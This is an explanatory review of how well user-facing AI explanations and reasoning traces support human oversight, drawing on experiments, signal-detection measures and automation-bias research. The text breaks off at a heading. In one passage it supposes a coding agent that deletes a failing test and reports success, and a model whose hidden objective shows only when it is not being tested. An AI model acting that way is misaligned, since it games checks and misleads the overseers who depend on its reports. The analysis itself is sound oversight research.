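# How much user-facing explanations contribute to AI oversight compared with internal interpretability

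## What users see, what developers see, and how oversight is measured

Oversight of an AI system means watching it closely enough to notice its faults and having the power to correct them. People oversee large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in two main ways. One is to read user-facing explanations, which include any account of an answer shown to the user, such as a written justification or a record of the model's reasoning. The other is internal interpretability, a set of methods that read or alter the numbers inside a model to learn what it represents and computes. Anyone using a chatbot can read its explanations, but internal methods require access to the model itself, which for most leading systems only the developer has. Developers can also take an approach between these two, using automated monitors that read the model's full reasoning text.

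Noticing a fault and correcting it can fall to different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats these as separate requirements, which it calls monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires cues that the overseer can observe in time to act, and intervention requires the means to stop, override or modify the system. A user can reject an answer or halt a task, but only the developer can retrain or withdraw the model, and the developer may never hear about the rejected answer.

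### From activations to the screen

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, includes a request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The model converts the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic transform these lists. The intermediate values are the model's activations, and the fixed numbers used in the arithmetic, set during training, are its weights. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

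Most leading models write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace affects the answer, since every later token depends on the tokens before it, and models do better at mathematics and programming when they produce one. But the trace preserves very little of the computation, because the model uses a huge number of activations to produce each token and outputs only the token.

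Many commercial products then shorten the trace. At Anthropic, a second model rewrites it as a reasoning summary. In the greatest common divisor example, the user sees a summary with a few lines of Euclid's algorithm, a method of repeated division, and then the answer, 21. The answer may include a justification, and the user can ask for another. A justification that the model writes after the answer is a post-hoc explanation. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from its "representation", the form in which users see it, because the form affects whether readers can find the steps that matter.

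The developer can read every stage of this process. Outside auditors see only what the developer allows. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the model's internals. But developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and inspect its activations and full trace. Users of closed models get a summary or only the answer.

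### What products displayed in late 2026

As of December 2026, most of the leading companies do not give customers the full reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's guide, no setting returns it, and OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning either. Google's *Gemini thinking* and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, which covers the Grok models, describe summaries alongside an encrypted form of the reasoning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek does return the chain of thought with the answer in its *Thinking Mode*, which is on by default. The table compares what each company returns through its API, the programming interface other firms use to build applications.

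| Company and model | Reasoning that a customer can read | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | None by default; a summary on request | Encrypted |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | None by default; a summary on request | Withheld or encrypted |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | None by default; a summary on request | Encrypted |
| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | A summary | Encrypted |
| DeepSeek, V4 | The full trace | Readable |

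When a firm builds an application on Claude Fable 5.2, its users see the summary only if the firm requests it and chooses to show it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries in their own products. The amount of detail can vary even between one company's products. In a forum thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user described giving the same puzzle about twelve coins to OpenAI's paid API and to Codex, its coding agent, after a change to Codex on 9 July 2026. The API returned whole paragraphs about the plan for the answer, while Codex returned five headings, including "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle".

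Anthropic says it encrypts the reasoning to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. Its *Preserved thinking* describes how a customer could edit earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. On the newest models, the API rejects conversations with such edits unless the customer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. The encryption makes oversight harder because a customer who receives a summary has no full trace to compare it with.

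### Four faults an overseer may need to catch

The simplest fault is a wrong answer. Suppose a model says the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 7. A user who only checks that 7 divides both numbers would accept this, but one who works through the divisions will find 21.

An undisclosed influence is harder to see. A model that screens job applications might rank one of two equally qualified candidates lower because of the name on the CV, and write that the candidate has less relevant experience. The ranking and the stated reason both look ordinary. Someone can detect the influence by changing the name and rerunning the application, or by examining the model's internals.

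Misconduct during a task occurs in the steps a model takes before giving its answer. A coding agent asked to repair a program that fails a test might delete the test and report success. The deletion would appear in the log of actions but not in the final message, and the trace may contain the plan.

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it. For example, training might leave a financial adviser model steering customers towards one bank's products, except when the conversation looks like a test. Every answer an inspector reads could then be sound. A customer sees only one conversation, so they cannot notice a pattern that runs across thousands.

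These faults overlap, since a hidden objective can lead to misconduct and an undisclosed bias can produce wrong answers, but different evidence exposes them. A user with an independent way of checking can catch the wrong divisor without knowing anything about the model. Someone can catch the biased ranking, the deleted test or the tilted advice only by learning how the model produced its output or what else it did.

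### Checking an answer and revealing its cause

Euclid's algorithm gives 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21. Anyone who can divide can check these lines, which prove that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. The proof holds whether the model carried out the divisions or reproduced the answer to a familiar textbook exercise and filled in the working afterwards.

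An explanation can also reveal why a model gave an answer without helping the user check it. If a model writes that it chose an answer because the user seemed to favour it, that may be accurate, and it is a good reason to be suspicious, but the user still has to find out whether the answer is right.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states the factors that determined the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) define a different property, error verifiability, as the degree to which a justification enables a reader to judge whether the answer is correct. They deliberately leave aside whether the justification reflects the model's real process, and their definition covers only the text the user sees, not any hidden chain of thought.

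Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's trace or actions can predict or detect a given behaviour. A trace that mentions deleting the test is enough to catch the coding agent, even if it omits half of what led there, so a trace can be monitorable without being fully faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail either because the trace is unfaithful or because the reasoning and the task are too difficult for that monitor, so even a faithful trace may not be monitorable. In the paper's security test, a jury of language models fell short even though it had the reference answer. Domain experts or code-analysis software might have done better, so anyone claiming that a trace is monitorable needs to name the monitor.

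### Measuring whether users can tell right from wrong

If a model is right nine times in ten, a user who accepts every answer will also be right nine times in ten without detecting a single error. Zhu and colleagues use this example to show why plain accuracy is a poor measure. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for studying how people separate a signal from noise, avoids the problem by scoring users separately on the model's correct and wrong answers.

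Let H be the share of correct answers that users accept, and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and response bias, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

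The formulas assume that each answer leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of wrong answers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and impressions of correct answers follow an equally wide curve centred on a higher point, d′. The user accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold k, so z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the user cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. The formula for c gives k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. The user leans towards accepting answers when c is negative and towards rejecting them when c is positive.

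False trust, a measure that Palod and colleagues use, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p is the proportion of the model's answers that are correct, then

false trust = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp].

An invented example shows how the measures come apart. Users judge 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones under three kinds of display.

| Display | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy | False trust |
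|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65.0% | 38.5% |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.84 | −0.86 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Informative explanation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75.0% | 27.3% |

With the persuasive explanation, users accept more of both the correct and the wrong answers. Their threshold for accepting an answer is lower but d′ is unchanged, so the rise in correct acceptances doesn't mean they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI for missing this kind of shift, since two designs can match on both while users weigh the evidence differently.

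False trust needs careful interpretation because it depends on how often the model is right. In this example, users who see only the answer have a false trust of 38.5% when half the answers are wrong. With the same H and F, their false trust would be 6.5% if the model were right 90% of the time. Users can also lower false trust by accepting very few answers.

Nor is a leaning towards acceptance always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best threshold, which multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the relative stakes of the two kinds of error. If nine answers in ten are correct and the stakes are equal, a user should reject an answer only when the evidence is at least nine times likelier to accompany a wrong answer than a correct one. If the stakes in catching an error are nine times greater than those in a needless rejection,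 the required ratio falls to one. (That paper counts a hit as an error caught, where H here counts correct answers accepted. The change of convention leaves d′ as it is and reverses the sign of c.)

Calculating d′ is harder in small experiments. In the study by Palod and colleagues, each participant judged four correct answers and four wrong ones. Someone who accepts all four correct answers has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number accepted and one to the total, which gives 4.5/5, or 0.9. Researchers can also pool everyone's judgments, but if people set different thresholds, the pooled d′ tends to be lower than the typical individual's.

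### Measuring what internal tools add

An investigator looking for a hidden objective has no single answer to accept or reject, so researchers test detection methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The measure that matters is uplift, which is the investigator's success rate with the tool minus their success rate without it, using everything they already had.

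Suppose investigators can find the planted behaviour in 50 of 100 models by questioning them, and a tool that reads activations also exposes it in 50. The tool's uplift is zero if these are the same 50 models, and could be as high as 50 percentage points if they are the other 50. Uplift can also be negative, when investigators follow a false lead from the tool or spend time on it that would have been better spent on questioning. A fair test gives investigators with and without the tool the same amount of time. It also includes some models with nothing to find, because otherwise an investigator who always reports a hidden objective would get a perfect detection score.

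### Why ratings of trust and helpfulness are not enough

Studies of explanations often ask users how much they trust a system or how helpful they found its reasoning. H and F can't be calculated from these ratings, because the ratings don't show which answers were wrong. If trust rises, users may be accepting more correct answers, more wrong answers, or both.

Researchers also sometimes ask users to rate something they cannot know. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants agreed in 83% of responses to post-hoc explanations that argued for the answer, against 56.5% of responses to the full reasoning trace. But the post-hoc explanations were written by a different model that had no part in producing the answers. Participants were rating how well they felt they understood, and that feeling did not come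 with more accurate judgments. They judged 58.3% of answers correctly with the post-hoc explanations and 60.4% with the trace.

Ratings can also agree with performance. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the 50 participants most often preferred a format that sets out a plan before carrying it out, but they raised false alarms on 19.2% of its correct traces, compared with 7.7% for plain step-by-step reasoning. The plain format also had the highest average ratings for reliance and ease of understanding. Readers need the error counts to tell which of these ratings to believe.

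## Do explanations and reasoning traces help users catch wrong answers?

Explanations usually make people more willing to accept an AI's answers, including wrong ones in several experiments. They are less reliable at helping people spot errors, and they help most clearly when they show users something they can easily check.

According to Palod and colleagues, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Explanations at that time typically highlighted the parts of the input that had most influenced a prediction. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that such explanations often don't improve people's decisions more than the prediction alone does. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites that result and reports a similar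 one for explanations written by a language model, which increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving average accuracy. Fewer participants beat the AI's accuracy when they read persuasive explanations than when they saw a neutral explanation or only the prediction.

### Exam problems that users could not solve

Palod and colleagues looked for participants who could follow the reasoning but not check the answer themselves, because someone who can solve a problem can ignore the explanation. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 generated the answers.

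The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of a two-dollar bonus for every misjudgment. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

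The table gives the share of correct answers that participants accepted (H), the share of wrong answers they accepted (F), and the discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) calculated from those two shares.

| Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
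| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

When participants saw only the answer, d′ was z(0.604) − z(0.542) = 0.264 − 0.105, or about 0.16, so they could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. When they saw the full trace, d′ was 0.674 − 0.100, or about 0.57. The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of wrong answers.

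This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' summary, which calls reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative". If the trace had only made people readier to accept answers, leaving d′ at 0.16, the trace group, which accepted 75% of correct answers, would also have accepted about 70% of wrong ones. It accepted 54%. The paper also states that traces increased false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) compared with the answer alone, but its figures show a decrease, from 47.3% without the trace to 41.9% with it.

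The sampling error is too large to tell whether the trace helps or hurts. Each acceptance rate comes from roughly 100 judgments. The 95% confidence interval for acceptance of correct answers runs from 65.7% to 82.5% with the trace and from 50.4% to 69.6% with the answer alone. The difference in d′ is 0.42, with an approximate interval of −0.09 to 0.93. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats all the judgments as independent, even though each person made eight of them and everyone shared four problems. The paper's regressions compare each display with the one showing arguments for and against, so they don't directly test the trace against the answer alone.

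Those regressions do give some support to two-sided explanations. The odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower with the answer alone than with arguments for and against (p = 0.032), though the raw difference in accuracy was 7.3 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). The evidence for a difference between two-sided and one-sided explanations is stronger. When the answer was wrong, participants who read only the argument for it had 1.73 times the odds of accepting it compared with those who read both sides (interval 1.11 to 2.70). Much of that difference reflects response bias, since the one-sided argument made people more likely to accept answers and the two-sided version did not. Two-sided explanations had no accuracy advantage over the full trace, as both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly.

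The arguments against an answer can also lack substance. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the model has evaluated an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but doesn't identify any in the model's solution. A reader who can't do the integral is warned that the answer may be wrong but has no way to check it.

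Participants' prior knowledge also seemed to matter. Those who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 63.6% when they also saw the trace. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly without the trace and 58.9% with it. These groups are small, but it makes sense that a trace would add little for someone who can already solve the problem.

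The paper's figures also imply that about 56% of answers were wrong when participants found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% of the others. Finding a trace unhelpful is therefore a reason for some suspicion, but participants treated it as a much stronger sign of a wrong answer than it was. They accepted only 35.6% of answers when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 86.7% when they found it helpful.

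### When most answers are correct

People using a leading model for everyday questions will meet far fewer errors than these participants did. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the acceptance rates H and F stay as they were in the experiment. If p is the proportion of answers that are correct, the share of users' rejections that are real errors is

(1 − F)(1 − p) / [(1 − F)(1 − p) + (1 − H)p].

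| Display | False trust | Rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Full trace | 3.7% | 8.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Arguments for and against | 3.5% | 8.0% |

Of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong. Users with the full trace would reject 23 of these, along with about 238 correct answers, so only one rejection in eleven would be justified. They would judge about 736 answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer would judge 950 correctly. The low false trust in the table mostly reflects the AI's accuracy.

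H and F would probably not carry over unchanged, because people who learn that an AI is usually right tend to accept its answers more readily, which raises both rates. It is more reasonable to assume that d′ would stay the same. If a missed error and a needless rejection are equally bad, a user with a d′ of 0.57 should reject an answer only when their impression of it is ln(19)/0.57, or about 5.1 standard deviations, below the midpoint between the two curves, which in practice never happens. The threshold that trace readers used would be best only if a missed error were about 15 times as bad as a needless rejection.

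If users look up the answers they reject, 238 unnecessary checks may be worth doing to catch 23 errors in medicine or law. They would not be worth the effort for someone asking about recipes.

### Explanations compared with sources and retrieved passages

Users can do better when the display includes evidence from outside the model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants read a response from a fictional assistant called Theta, then gave their own answer. The study varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer, and whether it supplied three clickable sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

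Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a task closer to office work, which was to check whether facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals were correct. About 30% of the facts were false; one, for example, moved a Scottish study to Alberta. A third of the participants had the whole article, a third had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The researchers prompted the model to justify each extracted fact, but it sometimes explained why a false fact was wrong.

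The next table compares the two experiments on the same scale. Kim and colleagues report the acceptance rates. The rates for the other experiment are calculated from overall acceptance and accuracy, assuming that exactly 30% of the facts were false.

| Task | Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Hard questions | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
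| Hard questions | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Hard questions | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |
| Extracted facts | Whole article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Extracted facts | Retrieved passages | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Extracted facts | Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.16 |

The first experiment produced negative values of d′ because the researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the correct ones. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers and cut acceptance of wrong ones by ten points, whereas explanations raised acceptance of both. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and offered no sources, 65.3% of participants said they would probably ask one if they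 had seen only the answer, compared with 27.6% if they had seen an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the answer they were shown was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues had also found these sources to be real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's links.

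An explanation could still expose an error when it contradicted itself. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these occurred naturally, so the difference may partly reflect the particular questions.

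In the second experiment, total accuracy hid a large change in which mistakes people made. Participants judged 85.7% of facts correctly with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences were not statistically significant. Yet readers of the explanation caught only about 41% of the false facts, against 74% for the article and 81% for the passages. Their d′ was hardly lower. They had become much more willing to accept, which meant they wrongly rejected very few true facts but missed most of the false ones. (The estimate of d′ is shaky when H is as high as 98%, because small changes in H then move z a lot.)

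The explanation group could not open the article, so the experiment tested explanations as a replacement for the evidence, not as a supplement to it. The instructions may also have encouraged acceptance. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but that AI had actually been prompted for a justification.

Access to evidence makes a large difference to the earlier calculation about rare errors. If an AI were right 95% of the time and readers of the full article kept the same H and F, about 30% of the answers they rejected would be wrong, compared with 9% for readers of the reasoning trace in the exam experiment.

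### Full traces, summaries and other formats

The largest experiment on traces found no benefit to users' scores. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems modelled on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered five of them correctly. Participants who saw only the AI's answer solved 6.18 problems on average, compared with 6.11 for those who also saw a summary of its reasoning and 5.46 for those who also saw the full trace. The researchers had predicted that both the summary and the full trace would raise scores.

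The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.37 problems worse with the summary to 0.23 better, so any gain is probably small. The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available to users, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open-weight model for that group. They also hid its final answer behind a button to make participants read the trace first. Either change might have contributed to the drop. Total scores also do not distinguish catching a wrong answer from following a correct one.

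Participants in all three groups believed they had solved about eight problems. They overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems with the answer alone, 1.96 with the summary and 2.44 with the full trace. The summary and the full trace both raised trust slightly, from 3.61 to about 3.8 on a five-point scale. Users who overestimate their scores by this much have less reason to double-check.

People can find errors in reasoning when the reasoning is short and they have been asked to look. Lim and colleagues planted a single error in each of 42 traces and asked participants to identify the faulty step. Participants found it in 95.5% of cases with plain step-by-step reasoning, but in 57.1% with a format that sets out a plan first. With a format that splits the problem into smaller ones, they found it in 90.5% of cases, but they also wrongly reported errors in correct traces most often, at 20.8%.

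These percentages come from few judgments. Each of the 50 participants saw each format once in this part of the study, sometimes with an error and sometimes without, so the difference in false alarms between the plain and plan-first formats is about three responses. The tests also differed slightly between formats, because for one of the three sets of problems the researchers could plant errors cleanly in only two of the six formats. The traces averaged about four steps, whereas a leading model's reasoning on a hard problem can run to many pages, and its users aren't told that it may contain a mistake.

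An answer can be right even when the reasoning shown with it is flawed. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a model's answers to factual questions with either sound or flawed reasoning. In one example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning first places Miami in California. Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. Anyone who rejected the Miami answer because of the California error had noticed a real mistake but wrongly inferred that the answer was false.

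The tone of the reasoning had at least as much effect as its content. Acceptance was 96% when one added sentence expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed hesitation. The researchers assigned these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so participants could not use them to judge its soundness. Whether the reasoning appeared immediately, after a delay or at the click of a button made no significant difference.

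### An experiment in which explanations helped

Written explanations had their best result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 university students in scientific and technical subjects ten LSAT questions, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was wrong on four of them. Twenty students saw each display.

| Display | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Questions answered correctly |
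|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations helped students follow more of the correct advice and recover from more of the wrong advice, the two columns that matter for discrimination. These students were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. To recover, a student had to reject the AI's choice and then pick the correct option from those that remained, so recovery can't be converted into F, which counts only acceptance of the wrong answer.

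The advantage in overall accuracy was statistically significant against every other display. The evidence for better recovery is less clear because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy. Recovery was 20 points higher than with the answer alone. A rough calculation from the 80 wrong-advice trials in each group gives an interval of 5 to 35 points for that gain, without accounting for each student contributing four of those trials. Students who read the explanations still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

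Much of the success may have come from explaining every answer option. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each option, including the ones it did not choose. Students could therefore compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for the alternatives, somewhat as participants in the exam experiment could compare arguments for and against. The summaries that Fernandes and colleagues tested condensed the model's reasoning towards its answer, and they produced no gain on the same kind of question. The two studies also used different participants and different questions, so showing that this was the reason would require an experiment that varied only which options were explained.

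The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel of a grid of shapes. In a first study, 27 students answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly unaided, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence stayed flat when they saw the answer and rose when they saw the explanation. In a second study with 100 students, those who read a model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of wrong answers, while those who saw its probabilities recovered from 37.5%, though the differences between displays narrowly missed statistical significance.

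### Whether checking is cheaper than doing the task

One possible reason for these mixed results is that an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes how Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. An AI proposed an exit from each maze, and online workers decided whether to accept it. Some saw written turn-by-turn directions, which take as long to follow as solving the maze. Others saw the route drawn on the maze, and in the simplest version the line changed colour where it ran through a wall.

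The written directions did not reduce overreliance (the acceptance of wrong answers) at any difficulty. The drawn routes reduced it when they visibly ran into a wall, and they helped most on the hardest mazes. On easy mazes, no explanation made a difference, since people could find the exit themselves. Offering a bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

The reasoning can be put in a simple inequality. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, q the chance that a check would expose the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and C the cost of the check in time and effort. Ignoring false alarms, checking is worthwhile when

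e × q × L > C.

Drawing the route makes an answer easier to check (lower C) and an error more likely to be caught (higher q), while a bonus raises the stakes (L). The inequality also implies that good models are hard to supervise in this way. If the error rate falls from 50% to 5%, checking is as worthwhile as before only if it takes a tenth of the effort or the stakes are ten times higher.

Several of the results above are consistent with the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Participants took 33.0 seconds per correct judgment with retrieved passages, compared with 45.8 seconds with the full article, and Irons and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy. A contradiction inside an explanation takes almost no effort to check, and it reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Checking a link takes a click and some reading, and most people didn't do it.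 Readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but point out that their two tasks also differed in the models and explanations they used.

However, an explanation that takes little effort to read does not necessarily help users catch errors. The model's explanations of extracted facts were the quickest display, at 25.4 seconds, but their readers missed the most errors. The explanations offered little to check against, so q was low. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's central argument in 2024, as Zhu and colleagues summarise it, was that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, because they do not let the person verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does allow this, since anyone can see whether the line crosses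 a wall.

The account leaves some results unexplained. On the LSAT questions, the experts' explanations were also brief and covered every option, yet students recovered from 36.2% of errors with them and 47.5% with the model's. Effort alone doesn't obviously explain that gap. Researchers also seldom measure C and q separately from the outcome they want to explain, so they can readily decide afterwards that an explanation that helped must have been easy to check. The maze experiments avoid this problem by varying the difficulty of the task and the simplicity of the explanation independently, but few real questions let a user check an answer by sight, as a maze does.

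### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu and colleagues turned the idea of verification into a score for models. A rater first judges an answer without a justification and then an answer with one. The score averages the rater's accuracy with the justification over four groups of answers:

v = ¼(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄).

Here a₁ is the rater's accuracy on wrong answers they initially accepted, a₂ on wrong answers they initially rejected, a₃ on correct answers they initially rejected, and a₄ on correct answers they initially accepted. The four groups have equal weight, so a rater who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing, however accurate the model is. Unlike d′, the score can change when a rater just becomes more or less willing to accept answers, but it separates errors that were obvious from the start from those the rater needed the justification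 to find.

Zhu and colleagues compared people and language models as raters on 40 competition mathematics problems. Nineteen undergraduates judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. They were already good at the task, so a justification could add little. Agreement between models and people was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues then used models as the raters for everything else, so their other results depend on how well models stand in for people.

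Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce the kind of response people prefer, can also lower scores. In one small open-weight model, the score for wrong answers that raters had initially accepted fell from 0.717 to 0.602 on school arithmetic problems after this training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes every response more fluent, which removes the awkwardness that used to help raters recognise wrong ones. If so, the earlier calculation for an AI that is right 95% of the time may be too optimistic, because it assumes the remaining errors would be as easy to spot as those in the experiment.

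Two methods consistently improved the scores, both by adding new information. For mathematics, the researchers compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to show where the attempts disagreed. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check. Rewording the justifications did not consistently improve the scores, nor did having the model express its confidence more accurately.

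## Automation bias: who follows wrong advice, and what reduces it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It is one reason explanations can lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Operators of automated industrial plants face a similar problem, because it is hard to keep watching a system that almost never fails. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can check answers against a known diagnosis and compare novices with specialists.

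### How a recommendation cuts a search short

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain and then consults an AI system. Other patients are waiting, so her attention is limited. Without the system, she would keep listing possible causes and looking for signs that distinguish them. If the system suggests a plausible diagnosis, she has a reason to stop earlier, perhaps before looking for evidence against that diagnosis.

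A clinician makes an error of commission if she follows a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission if she fails to act on a condition because the system didn't flag it. Heavy workloads, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make automation bias more likely. The paper concludes that various measures can reduce the bias but none reliably removes it.

An explanation might keep a clinician looking by naming a sign she can check on the patient, or it might lead her to stop by making the search feel complete. It doesn't reduce errors of omission, because a system doesn't explain a condition it never mentioned. Nearly all the experiments below measure errors of commission, in which users follow wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about what users miss when the AI fails to mention a problem.

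People can follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into standard risk categories. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the product, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to an AI. Errors may be rarer in a real clinic.

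### Lay people judging moles

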